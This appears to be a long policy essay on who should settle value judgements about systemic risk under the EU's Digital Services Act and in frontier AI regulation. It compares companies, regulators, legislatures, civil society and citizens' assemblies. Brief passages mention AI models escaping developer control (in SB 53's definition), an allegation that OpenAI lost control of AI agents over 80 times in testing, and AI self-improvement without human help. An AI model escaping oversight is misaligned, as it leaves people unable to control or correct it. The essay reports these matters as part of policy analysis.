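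Supporters of democracy hold that people who must live with a common decision, and reasonably disagree about it, should each have an equal say in it. No expert can prove that a society should accept more falsehoods in exchange for fewer wrongly demoted posts, so an engineer's preference deserves no more weight than a bus driver's. Both can vote for Parliament, whereas only the engineer might have a say inside a company such as TikTok. Palumbo's argument is mainly legal, but he also says that leaving such choices to companies and the Commission raises concerns about legitimacy and democratic decision-making.

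*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) explains that systemic risks also affect people who never agreed to a platform's terms. A company therefore cannot justify its value judgements solely by saying that its users chose the service and accepted those terms. If a platform with 45 million users in the EU distorts an election, the other 405 million people also have to live with the result, and they cannot opt out by leaving the platform.

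Elections to the European Parliament do not give people an equal say either. Malta has six seats and Germany 96, but Germany's population is so much larger that a Maltese vote carries roughly nine times as much weight. Most people under 18 cannot vote, although many disputes under the DSA are about protecting them. Voters also cannot choose a position on a single issue such as infinite scroll, because each party offers one programme covering everything from farming to defence.

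The flaws of elected bodies do little to support leaving these decisions to companies, which give most of the people affected no say at all. The European Commission is closer to an elected body, since the European Parliament elects its president and can dismiss the whole Commission. Political equality is therefore a strong argument against giving companies the final word, but a weaker one against giving it to the Commission.

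### Conflicts described as risks

Griffin argues that the language of risk affects who can take part in a decision. Political conflicts have winners and losers, but the DSA describes risks to "public health" or "civic discourse" as if the whole public had the same interests. It then seems natural to ask specialists how to reduce those risks. Griffin calls this depoliticisation. The conflict continues, but people now have to present their side of it as evidence.

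Griffin's main example is children's mental health. Some feminists worry about videos that promote narrow ideals of beauty, some conservatives see information about gay and transgender people as the danger, and others blame addictive design. She accepts that the mental health problems are real. But before researchers can measure the risk, someone has to decide which of these to treat as its source, and that decision depends partly on political views.

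Griffin (2024) says in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* that regulators tend to describe civil-society groups as sources of evidence rather than of political views. Similarly, under the DSA's recitals, platforms should consult the groups "most affected by the risks", so someone must already have decided what the risks are.

A report from CERRE, a think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities, inadvertently supports her point. *Cross-cutting Issues for DSA Systemic Risk Management* (2024) recommends comparing the platforms' assessments to harmonise definitions, data and "understandings of norms and policy goals". Political parties compete over policy goals, unlike technical questions such as how to count false posts, which experts can agree on.

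Griffin also argues that the DSA excludes some questions because each company assesses only its own service. Most large platforms ban sexually explicit content, and each can defend its ban as a way to protect children. No company has to ask what happens to adults' freedom of expression, or to sex workers, when almost every large platform has the same ban. A company also will not conclude that it should give up targeted advertising, even if that business model causes many of the risks it reports.

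However, Griffin's own account gives a reason to doubt that elected bodies would do better. She suggests that the DSA is vague partly because lawmakers with incompatible views about what was wrong with platforms could still agree that platforms posed risks. If the Commission sent the question of civic discourse back to them, they might well produce another vague compromise.

The Commission has also been bolder than she expected. She predicted that the threat of litigation could push it towards "safe" interpretations that leave business models alone, but in 2026 it told TikTok to phase out infinite scroll and stop using viewing time to choose videos. These findings are preliminary, however, and its fines for poor risk management have so far concerned illegal products, which fits her prediction better.

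Her argument is most convincing on the questions the DSA excludes. A regulator that examines one company at a time cannot decide whether advertising should pay for most of Europe's online public debate. Only the legislature can change the rules for the whole market.

### Companies that assess themselves

Even a company that accepts the public's goals has an incentive to pursue them cheaply. In *Risky business?*, Griffin and Fornasari (2025) compare the DSA with the EU's 2024 supply-chain directive, which requires large companies to address harm to workers and the environment among their suppliers. Both laws rely on methods that companies developed to manage risks to their own business. These methods are designed to find the most profitable balance between the cost of a harm and the cost of preventing it, which is almost never zero risk. When the public suffers the harm, however, much of its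 cost never appears in the company's accounts.

Suppose a platform can redesign its feed for €50 million and prevent 1,000 cases of serious harm, or add a warning for €1 million and prevent 100. If preventing a case is worth €100,000 to society, the redesign has a net benefit of €50 million and the warning €9 million. But the company saves €49 million by choosing the warning. If it sees a 20% chance that the Commission will fine it for that choice, the fine would have to exceed €245 million to make the redesign cheaper.

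Griffin and Fornasari think the Commission would find it hard to win such a case, because it would have to show that the warning falls outside any reasonable interpretation of the law, while the company would only have to show that its own interpretation is reasonable. If the chance of a fine were 5% instead of 20%, the fine would have to exceed €980 million.

Their evidence comes mainly from other fields. Large brands often require good working conditions in their contracts, then demand prices and deadlines that suppliers cannot meet without violating those requirements. France passed a "duty of vigilance" law in 2017, after more than a thousand garment workers died in the 2013 Rana Plaza disaster in Bangladesh. Griffin and Fornasari report that in early cases under that law, the courts focused on whether a company had drawn up a vigilance plan and largely deferred to the company on the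 plan's contents.

Platforms have similar opportunities. Griffin points out that a company could use software to hide content that advertisers dislike and present it as a child-safety measure. Even if everyone involved is sincere, its compliance staff may find it easier to reword a policy than to persuade another department to spend expensive engineers' time on a better filter.

The comparison with supply chains is limited, because a brand depends on distant factories it does not run, while a platform controls its own feed and must give the Commission internal data on demand. The fines against Temu and AliExpress show that a supervisor can catch companies that underestimate their own risks. But both cases concerned illegal products, and Griffin and Fornasari expected the Commission to succeed mainly where it relied on conventional standards. They also note that the Commission's first decision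 on risk assessment concerned a procedural failure, since TikTok had launched its TikTok Lite app without first assessing the risks. That case still led TikTok to withdraw a programme that rewarded users for watching videos.

Companies also lobby legislators. Parliament wanted the supply-chain directive to include firmer duties to pay suppliers more, but negotiators dropped them. By late 2025, under pressure from business, the EU institutions were negotiating to weaken the directive, including its common rules on when victims can sue.

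Companies can still influence a decision made by Parliament, but their influence is easier to see because anyone can compare Parliament's proposals on suppliers' pay with the final text. By contrast, Meta put child abuse material and intellectual property infringement in the same tier of remaining risk, and nobody outside the company can tell why.

### Knowledge and speed

The usual case for leaving decisions to companies is that they understand their own services better than anyone else. Griffin and Fornasari criticise this approach but fairly summarise the argument that a company can fit a general duty to its own business more efficiently than a legislator can with uniform rules. A platform, unlike a parliament, can show a new feed to 1% of its users on Monday and know by Friday whether they see fewer harmful videos.

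Regulators have a different kind of knowledge because they can compare services. CERRE argues that some risks arise from connections between platforms, for example when people use automated tools to post the same material on several of them. A company that looks only at its own data would miss part of the problem.

Open-ended duties also adapt to new technology better than detailed ones. Parliament and the Council adopted the DSA a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, yet the Commission could apply it to ChatGPT's search function in 2026 without an amendment. A law that listed the dangers of social media feeds as they were in 2022 would probably not have covered that function.

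But a company can understand how a feed works and still not know how much media pluralism to give up for more convenient answers. Eder similarly argues that outside specialists' advice reflects choices that are "not neutral", and that different experts would recommend different measures. Companies know more partly because they control the data, and the DSA tries to narrow that gap by giving researchers access. Griffin warns that relying on companies' expertise can erode the state's own over time.

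Regulators are not always faster than legislators. After three years, the Commission has not decided whether X's measures against harmful content are adequate. Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes.

The argument that technology changes too quickly for legislatures supports flexibility on some matters more than others. The legislature can leave open which services and techniques a law covers, because these change quickly, and still decide that teenagers' sleep matters more than adults' convenience. New technology sometimes creates a conflict that lawmakers never considered, and someone has to act before they do. This supports letting companies and regulators decide provisionally, but it is a poor reason to make their decisions permanent.

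### Learning from repeated assessments

Eder agrees that companies should not set the standards for systemic risk, because they want to maximise profits, and he does not want the Commission to set them either. He proposes turning the DSA's yearly cycle into a "virtuous loop". Platforms would consult civil-society groups for every assessment, and guidance from the Commission and the Board would specify what that consultation must involve. Civil society would gradually work out the standards, and the Commission would penalise platforms that ignored it.

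CERRE also expects continual learning from the yearly assessments if companies report consistent data over time. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the French and British regulators supported or contributed to its project, but the authors alone are responsible for its conclusions.

The early results are disappointing. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) judges the second round of published reports on four criteria: whether the company examines its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understands civic discourse, whether outsiders can check that its measures work, and how openly it describes its staff and consultations. Meta, Google and LinkedIn received twelve ratings in total, on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". One was "very weak", seven were "weak" and four were "limited", the middle of the scale.

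This was only a partial test of Eder's idea, because the loop had hardly begun to work. The Board published its first overview in November 2025, the same month as the second round of reports, so companies could not have learned from it. The first fine for a poor risk assessment came six months later. By the 2026 reports, most of the services that Scott and Jahangir examined were comparing their child protection measures with the Commission's guidelines. Platforms do seem to learn, but so far mostly from the authority that can fine them, which is a difficulty for Eder, who wants civil society to supply the standards.

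Before the DSA, platforms could talk to campaigners without legal consequences. Eder warned that under the DSA a rejected suggestion could count against them, which gives their lawyers a reason to discourage any consultation that regulators do not require. Liberties and EPD found that platforms list their meetings with outside groups but do not show that these meetings changed any assessment or measure. This is consistent with Eder's warning, although both organisations are among the groups that want more influence.

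Public reporting may help in simpler cases. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, notes that advertising settings, once purely commercial decisions, now appear in yearly reports that competitors and journalists can read. Most companies state in these reports that they do not show minors personally targeted advertisements. But the DSA separately bans profiling-based advertising to minors, so the companies are reporting on a rule that the legislature wrote.

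Repetition also improves some judgements more than others. A platform that estimates the number of scam advertisements every year can check its estimates against later evidence and correct its method. If it decides every year that adults' privacy matters more than keeping children off a site, no later evidence can show that it gave privacy the wrong weight. Eder himself warns against letting technical standards obscure such questions. He proposes more participation by civil society, but accepts that well-organised groups can dominate it. Griffin adds that many of these groups depend on private donors, including the platforms.

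### Governments with power over speech

Eder argues for keeping public authorities out of the details because public debate influences who wins elections, so a government that sets limits for that debate can influence whether it stays in power. Eder contrasts this with state limits on how much carbon dioxide a factory may emit, which few people object to.

Griffin concedes much of this, although she is one of the sharpest critics of corporate power. She considers it highly likely that governments would use detailed rules on content moderation to limit political freedoms, repress dissent or target unpopular minorities. Del Campo and colleagues also worry that a Commission that respects free speech today may have a more authoritarian successor with the same vague powers.

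This is a serious argument against detailed government control of speech, but it does not show that companies should decide instead. Governments can also pressure companies in private, and Griffin thinks the risk framework makes that easier. Platforms have an incentive to remove whatever officials seem to dislike, and users may never learn why a post disappeared. When a parliament restricts speech, people can read the law, campaign against it and challenge it in court. She cites recent European crackdowns on climate and pro-Palestinian activists as proof that such laws can still be repressive, but journalists documented the crackdowns and the people affected could fight back.

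Griffin also argues that more state power does not necessarily mean less corporate power. If a government wants to control political speech and a company wants to avoid an expensive redesign, both may be happy to blame harmful users. The company can adjust its existing filters at little cost, the government gets more control, and neither has to discuss the company's business model.

The same danger is therefore a reason to worry about any vague power, especially the Commission's, because the Commission can threaten large fines without a new law. Better incentives would reduce it somewhat. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, want national regulators to make clear that careless removal of content can itself be a systemic risk.

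### Majorities and rights

An equal vote does not protect people who are always outvoted. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 6% of posts by a minority that makes up 5% of a platform's users, and 1% of everyone else's. If all users post equally often, the overall error rate is 1.25%. Most voters will experience an error rate of 1% and may consider it acceptable in exchange for less abuse, even though the minority loses six times as large a share of its posts. Griffin reports that mistaken removals tend to affect marginalised groups disproportionately.

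Del Campo and colleagues would therefore put human rights at the centre of the DSA instead of treating them as one group of risks among four. Courts and international bodies have interpreted these rights for about 80 years, which gives companies, regulators and users shared terms for arguing their disputes. For example, officials could use the Convention on the Rights of the Child to decide what "the protection of minors" requires. They expect resistance from activists, who may find that freedom of expression often takes precedence over their causes, and from the Commission, whose authority grows with broader interpretations of the risks.

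Rights are more useful for ruling out some answers than for choosing among the rest. In the dispute over age checks, both sides can appeal to the Charter, one citing children's right to protection and the other adults' right to privacy. Del Campo and her co-authors admit that human rights are often vague. Eder doubts that rights can provide detailed standards for how a platform should rank posts.

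Access to the courts is also uneven. Companies can challenge a designation or a fine and have the money to do so, but Griffin and Fornasari write that Articles 34 and 35 are not considered clear enough to give individuals rights they can enforce in court. If that is correct, judges will mostly hear complaints that the Commission has demanded too much, and rarely that a platform has done too little.

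The argument from rights is compatible with elected bodies making these value judgements, as long as courts have final authority over what those bodies may not do. A court can strike down a filter that silences a minority, but it is much less able to decide which of several lawful filters a platform should use.

### Ends and means

A popular compromise is that legislatures should set the goals and experts choose how to reach them. In the *Pfizer* judgment on antibiotics in animal feed, the court divided the work similarly. Griffin and Fornasari think the DSA and the supply-chain directive both assume that people already agree on the goals and that only the choice of measures remains.

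The compromise works well for illegal products. The legislature decides how safe a phone charger has to be, and specialists decide how many chargers to test and how to find dangerous sellers. The specialists may disagree about the best method, but they can all tell whether fewer unsafe chargers reach customers. The legislature still has to decide roughly how much checking is worth its cost.

Decision by elected bodies works badly when the goal is too vague to guide the choice of measures. Griffin observes that the DSA requires "effective" measures, but nobody can judge effectiveness without agreeing on what a measure should achieve. For example, a platform that wants to protect civic discourse might test demoting posts from sources it has not verified and hiding abusive replies, but it could not judge which is more effective without deciding what protecting civic discourse means.

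| Average per month | Now | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts that a user sees | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Small news sites that a user sees | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Users who post about politics | 20% | 18% | 26% |

Someone who thinks civic discourse mainly requires accurate information will prefer measure A, while someone who cares more about participation and a variety of sources will prefer measure B. The legislature has told the platform to protect civic discourse, but that instruction does not favour either measure, so whoever chooses between them decides what the goal means.

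The legislature could decide that accuracy comes first. That would favour A, but the platform would still need to know how many small news sites it may sacrifice for each false post it avoids. No law could answer every question of this kind in advance, but the legislature could settle the most important ones, such as whether a platform may ever make lawful news harder to find.

Legislators also face a difficulty, because people often discover what they want only when they see what they would have to give up for it. A member of parliament might oppose age checks if adults have to upload a passport, but support them if an app can confirm a user's age without revealing anything else. Her views on privacy and protecting children are the same in both cases, but the app makes it easier to protect both, so she can reasonably choose a more ambitious goal. Legislators therefore need to hear from experts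 before they set a goal and again once the experts know what sacrifices it would require.

Even the experts' estimates involve value judgements about how much evidence is enough, as Rudner and Douglas argued. The compromise is still a useful rough guide to who should do most of the work, but it fails for civic discourse and "society as a whole", where the disagreement is greatest.

### Whether the arguments apply equally to AI models

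The argument from political equality is in one respect stronger for AI models than for online platforms, because the harm may be irreversible. Parliament can pass another law if it regrets a decision on infinite scroll, but no later vote can undo the damage if someone uses a model to help release an engineered virus, so people who want a say need it beforehand. A badly informed vote is also more dangerous for the same reason.

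Self-interest is also a worse problem. A company worth €200 billion that causes €2 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so even heavy liability would not make it bear the full risk. Its managers may care deeply about avoiding a catastrophe, but they know that a competitor could release a similar model first.

One company's caution may also achieve little. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a company's safeguards are less effective if its competitors do not match them, which the companies acknowledge. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and three of the models block 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack while the fourth blocks 50%. An attacker who can use all four will choose the fourth and get help half of the time. If one of the strict companies raises its rate to 99%, the attacker will still get help just as often. Only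 a rule that binds all four companies solves the problem, although either a regulator or a parliament could write such a rule.

No EU institution can bind everyone who develops or uses the most advanced AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that this technology has no single centre of control, and that an agreement among the leading laboratories would not bind others. Governments and their armed forces also use these systems, and the AI Act does not cover military uses. Voters can influence their own government's programmes, but only if they know the programmes exist.

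Secrecy limits public debate about AI more than debate about platforms. Evaluators cannot publish the exact questions a model answered about a pathogen without helping attackers. But voters do not need those details to judge whether a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people is acceptable. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar distinction for classified programmes. Governments would record their decisions in a register and could keep a record's contents secret, but not its existence.

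Experts have less settled knowledge about AI than about chemicals or bridges. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes AI companies' own thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. The companies still know their models best, but they cannot claim that their thresholds follow from an established science of AI risk.

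*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to define acceptable risk and how to weigh competing goals when the effects are uncertain. It names affected members of the public among those who should work on the first problem. For the second, it names only companies' safety and policy teams and specialists, including researchers in applied ethics. That division is hard to justify, because deciding how much medical progress to give up for a lower risk of an attack is as much a value judgement as deciding what risk is acceptable.

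Elected bodies would face the same lack of knowledge. Parliament could prohibit models that create more than a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, but no existing test could reliably show whether a model meets that limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that people tend to base thresholds on what they can measure, even where this captures only part of the risk. A statutory limit might therefore lead companies to improve their test results rather than the safety of their models. Legislators are better placed to decide which harms matter most, or whether a company must prove its model is safe before releasing it.

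Speed is a better argument for letting experts decide in AI regulation than in platform regulation. Developers release new models every few months, and a model's abilities may surprise even the people who trained it. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, someone has to be able to stop the release within a week, and only the company or a regulator can act that quickly. They can still follow priorities that Parliament set a year earlier.

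The danger of censorship is usually smaller when governments restrict what AI models can say about weapons than when they regulate political speech. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does not suppress anyone's political opinion, so legislators and regulators can set strict rules on weapons without gaining much power over public debate. They may instead be too lenient and tolerate dangerous abilities that their own armed forces want. The concern about censorship applies fully when a chatbot answers questions about immigration or a candidate's record, because a government that prescribed those answers could influence what millions of voters read before an election.

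## Ways to give elected bodies and the public a larger part

Legislatures can settle a value judgement in the law itself, keep a veto over rules that others write later, or let experts estimate a risk and leave the decision to politicians. The public can also take part directly. Governments have tried all of these methods, but much of the experience comes from outside the EU or from other fields, such as food safety.

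### Writing the choice into statute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An earlier version of the bill set the number at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but legislators had halved it by September 2025.

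These numbers make the law's value judgements visible, and voters who disagree with them can see who voted for them. The law counts a serious injury the same as a death, and its thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in damage imply, very roughly, a value of $20 million per person. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm sets thresholds at least 20 times higher for people and at least 100 times higher for damage.

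But the figure covers only severity, and the Act sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The legislature has decided which harms are catastrophic and left companies to decide how much risk of them is acceptable. The Act also counts each incident separately, so a model could contribute to ten incidents with 40 deaths each without any of them counting as catastrophic.

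The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap in SB 53. It triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. In November California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

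California's legislators are trying to close such gaps. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills from 7 December. AB 1 would have state-assigned evaluators examine the largest developers, and would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing power companies devote to AI research.

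California's legislature can move fairly quickly, since SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to the governor's signature. However, bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to speed them up (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A law passed in 2027 would therefore normally start in 2028, but Thomas Woodside, whose organisation sponsors both bills, thinks AI systems might begin to improve themselves without human help in 2027.

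Lobbyists and other politicians can also weaken a statute. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. A stricter bill passed both chambers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, would for three years override state laws on AI model development.

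Some experts prefer to keep detailed standards out of the law for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois, argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the state checking their claims.

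That argument applies to technical rules more than to the question of how much harm is too much, and SB 53 treats the two differently. Each year California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update technical definitions, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations for a "frontier" model, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

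A legislature can also decide that neither companies nor regulators should have to act on a risk. The UK's Online Safety Bill of March 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess lawful content harmful to adults and to state how they treat it. Ministers would have named the main kinds of content in regulations, with Parliament's approval. Critics, including members of the governing party, feared that platforms would remove lawful speech as a precaution. The government withdrew these duties in November 2022, and the Act passed without them in October 2023.

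The UK's Online Safety Act gives adult users part of the judgement by requiring the largest platforms to offer tools for seeing less of certain content, such as racist abuse or posts that encourage suicide. For children, Parliament wrote the list of harms itself. Since July 2025, platforms have had to keep children from seeing pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

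The UK therefore has a clearer answer than the EU on lawful content, but reaching it took four and a half years from the government's first detailed plan. The EU adopted the DSA within two years of the Commission's proposal, perhaps partly because the Act left such questions open.

### Keeping a veto over later rules

A legislature that cannot foresee every question can reserve a say over the rules that others write later. How much influence this gives it depends on who has to gather a majority:

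| Later rule | Who can stop it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act of the Commission | European Parliament or Council | a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments |
| Implementing act of the Commission | committee of national representatives | usually a qualified majority against it |
| Code by Ofcom, the UK regulator | either House of the UK Parliament | a vote against it within 40 days |
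| DSA guidelines of the Commission | neither Parliament nor Council | no vote takes place |

For the European Parliament to block a delegated act, such as a change to the AI Act's computing threshold, 361 of its 720 members must vote to object. If 340 vote to object and 260 vote against objecting, the act still takes effect. Members can only reject the whole act, not amend it.

The Commission has used delegated acts to set procedural rules for DSA audits and for researchers' access to platform data, and neither Parliament nor the Council blocked those acts. The DSA does not let the Commission define civic discourse by delegated act, and the case law on essential elements suggests that the DSA could not. Delegated acts are therefore better suited to narrower choices, such as how platforms must measure children's exposure to harmful videos.

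National governments vote on implementing acts, but Parliament does not. Until the legislature removed the option in July 2026, the Commission could have used an implementing act to approve an AI code of practice. That would have given governments a vote on the drafters' decision to leave discrimination off the compulsory list of risks, but not the members of Parliament who objected most strongly. Approval without a vote is faster but lets governments only advise.

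In the UK, Ofcom writes codes that explain how platforms can meet their duties. It sends each draft to the responsible minister, who lays it before Parliament. Ofcom's first codes, on illegal content, reached Parliament in December 2024 and took effect in March 2025. The codes on children reached Parliament in April 2025 and took effect in July. Neither House rejected any of them. Parliament's influence is hard to judge, because Ofcom may have avoided controversial measures from the start, knowing that it needed Parliament's consent.

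Under the UK model, ministers can also direct the regulator, Ofcom, to change a draft code for exceptional reasons, such as national security or public safety. That makes an elected politician responsible, but it also lets the government influence rules on what people see online. A milder method is for the minister to write a statement of strategic priorities, which Parliament can reject and Ofcom must take into account. The first such statement for online safety took effect in July 2025. By contrast, the Commission chooses its own enforcement priorities under the DSA.

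The EU could adopt part of this model for the Commission's guidelines. In *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the Commission asked for public comments on new guidance on generative AI and manipulation, but no elected body votes on the result. If the Commission had to lay such guidelines before Parliament and the Council for 40 days, members could object to a recommendation that platforms demote lawful falsehoods. However, platforms might treat guidelines as binding once the legislature had let them pass, even though the DSA does not require them to.

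### Separating assessment from decision

EU food law, adopted in 2002 after the mad cow disease crisis, separates risk assessment from risk management. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) estimates how likely and how serious a harm is. The Commission and national governments then decide what to do, as the judges in *Pfizer* thought they should. When deciding, they can also consider ethics, costs and whether officials can enforce a ban. Applying this model to systemic risk would take the decision about acceptable risk away from companies.

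Under this model, governments that answer to voters make the decision, but it can go back to the Commission if they disagree. This happened with glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller that EFSA assessed after manufacturers applied in December 2019 to renew its approval. In July 2023, EFSA reported that it had found no critical areas of concern, although some data were missing. Governments then voted twice without reaching a qualified majority for or against renewal, so the Commission had to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years.

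Glyphosate also raised the problem of evidence that companies hold. Manufacturers had paid for many of the safety studies and kept some secret. In 2017, more than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative calling for a ban and for more reliable studies. The Commission refused the ban but proposed a transparency law, which has applied since March 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA of relevant studies before starting them, and EFSA publishes the studies they submit. The Commission can also ask EFSA to order its own studies to check the companies' results.

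Registering tests in advance matters because a company could otherwise repeat a test and submit only the best result. Suppose a harmful product has a 30% chance of appearing safe in any one test. If the company runs five independent tests, the product has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of appearing safe in at least one. AI developers could register tests of dangerous capabilities before running them, and platforms could register experiments on their feeds.

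Registration would not help with incidents that a company never plans to study. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* warns that corporate risk management makes others depend on information from the corporations, which can then shape how everyone else understands the risk. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted letters. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to obtain such records, a scientific agency would need strong inspection powers.

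The AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate models, but the Commission would then both assess the risk and decide what to do about it. The legislature could instead follow the model of food law and have an independent agency run the tests, while the Commission and national governments decide how to respond.

A greater difficulty is that assessment is slow. A weedkiller does not change during three and a half years of assessment, but an AI developer will have replaced its model several times by then. The company or regulator would still have to make urgent decisions. The agency also could not estimate damage to civic discourse until politicians had explained what they wanted to protect.

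SB 53 used a looser version of this division. The amendments described in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* drew on recommendations from an expert group that the governor had convened. The experts advised once, and legislators then decided what to enact. This is faster than assessing every product, but it gives politicians no say over any particular model.

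### Civil society groups

In *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) studied how civil society takes part in risk management under the DSA. They held a one-day workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 people: four representatives of digital rights organisations, four from groups working on free speech and online abuse, three researchers, a journalist, an activist and an organiser of content moderators. They also conducted 21 interviews, six of which focused on people far from EU policymaking, such as members of grassroots groups and organisations in smaller or poorer member states.

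The participants tried to influence systemic-risk decisions in six ways: research, lobbying platforms, lobbying regulators, strategic lawsuits, formal complaints and media campaigns. They considered lobbying the platforms the least useful of these. Companies often sent junior or public relations staff to meetings, and researchers who shared their findings rarely learned whether anyone had used them. Some participants thought that platforms had become less responsive since the DSA came into force, possibly because they feared revealing breaches.

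This is a problem for Eder's "virtuous loop", which depends on platforms listening to civil society. Many participants had more hope for lawsuits, even though Articles 34 and 35 are difficult to enforce directly in court. A lawsuit can also draw attention to a problem or force a company to release information.

Participants found the Commission more receptive than platforms, but not equally receptive to everyone. Well-funded organisations with contacts in Brussels, or whose concerns matched the Commission's priorities, often valued their meetings with officials. Groups working on violence against minorities or algorithmic discrimination found access harder, and the moderators' union said it was not even aware of such meetings. One interviewee had heard that officials did not want "anecdotal evidence". Such a preference favours organisations that can afford large quantitative studies over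 those that collect the experiences of people who suffer abuse.

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin use the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice to distinguish three obstacles to participation. Some groups lack money, staff or time. Others have the means but are not invited. Others attend but find officials do not take their concerns seriously. These obstacles need different remedies, since a travel grant helps a Romanian women's group attend a workshop in Brussels but does not make officials listen to it. Funding can also affect independence, as one participant said that private donors influence which topics organisations work on.

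The study is small, and all the participants worked on issues related to online hate and abuse. The researchers chose them for their variety, so the results show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common they are. Some participants praised the Commission, and others thought it was doing its best at a difficult task. Participants in a March 2025 expert workshop, described in Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, also complained that they could not tell how the Commission chose its priorities. Some warned researchers against becoming an extension of the regulator.

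Correia de Carvalho and Griffin recommend that regulators judge platforms partly by how inclusively they consult. They also recommend that regulators pay for under-represented groups to take part, and accept qualitative research and topics outside their current priorities. These changes would bring in more views, but would not give everyone an equal say. The researchers acknowledge that civil-society organisations do not directly represent the general public. Some of these organisations want platforms to remove more hateful content while others worry about freedom of expression, so officials still have to decide between them.

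### Citizens chosen at random

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems because its members are chosen at random, usually with quotas for age, sex, region and education. They hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. The organisers normally pay members' expenses, so people with little money or no contacts in Brussels can take part.

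Assemblies suit questions in which the facts are reasonably clear but the values conflict. In the earlier election example, members could learn what the two filter settings do and then decide how many wrongly demoted posts they would accept to catch one falsehood. Suppose 60% of 150 members choose the stricter setting. If the members were a random sample of the public, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so a majority of the public would probably reach the same view after the same discussion. But many people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in politics than those who decline.

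During its presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, Belgium convened a panel of sixty randomly selected residents to discuss AI. They met over three weekends between February and April and recommended how the EU should handle the technology. But Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the law's main choices.

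Companies have also asked the public about their models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants compared possible answers to contentious questions, and OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The preferences mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages but decided for itself which changes to adopt.

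The survey had a more direct effect than the Belgian panel because OpenAI could change its rules immediately. But it gave respondents little power, since the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. It also asked how a model should respond to users, not how much risk of a catastrophe the company may take.

A citizens' assembly has more influence when a legislature commits to responding. In Ireland, 99 citizens discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 at parliament's request. A parliamentary committee examined their recommendations, and voters approved a constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. The EU could give an assembly a similar role by asking it one precise question, such as whether platforms should be allowed to demote lawful falsehoods before an election, and requiring Parliament and the Council to debate its answer.

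An assembly would take months, so it cannot decide on individual models or urgent cases. Organisers could also steer the result through their choice of experts and questions, which is a good reason not to let a platform or the Commission department that enforces the law organise it. An assembly can inform elected politicians, but voters cannot remove its randomly chosen members, so it does not make anyone answerable for the decision.

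### The DSA evaluation

The EU could consider such changes in its evaluation of the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission aims to finish by November 2027. The Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026, which runs until 22 January 2027, and also plans more targeted consultations. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, mentions the law's scope, its overlap with other legislation and its codes of conduct. It does not mention the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, although its list of topics is not complete.

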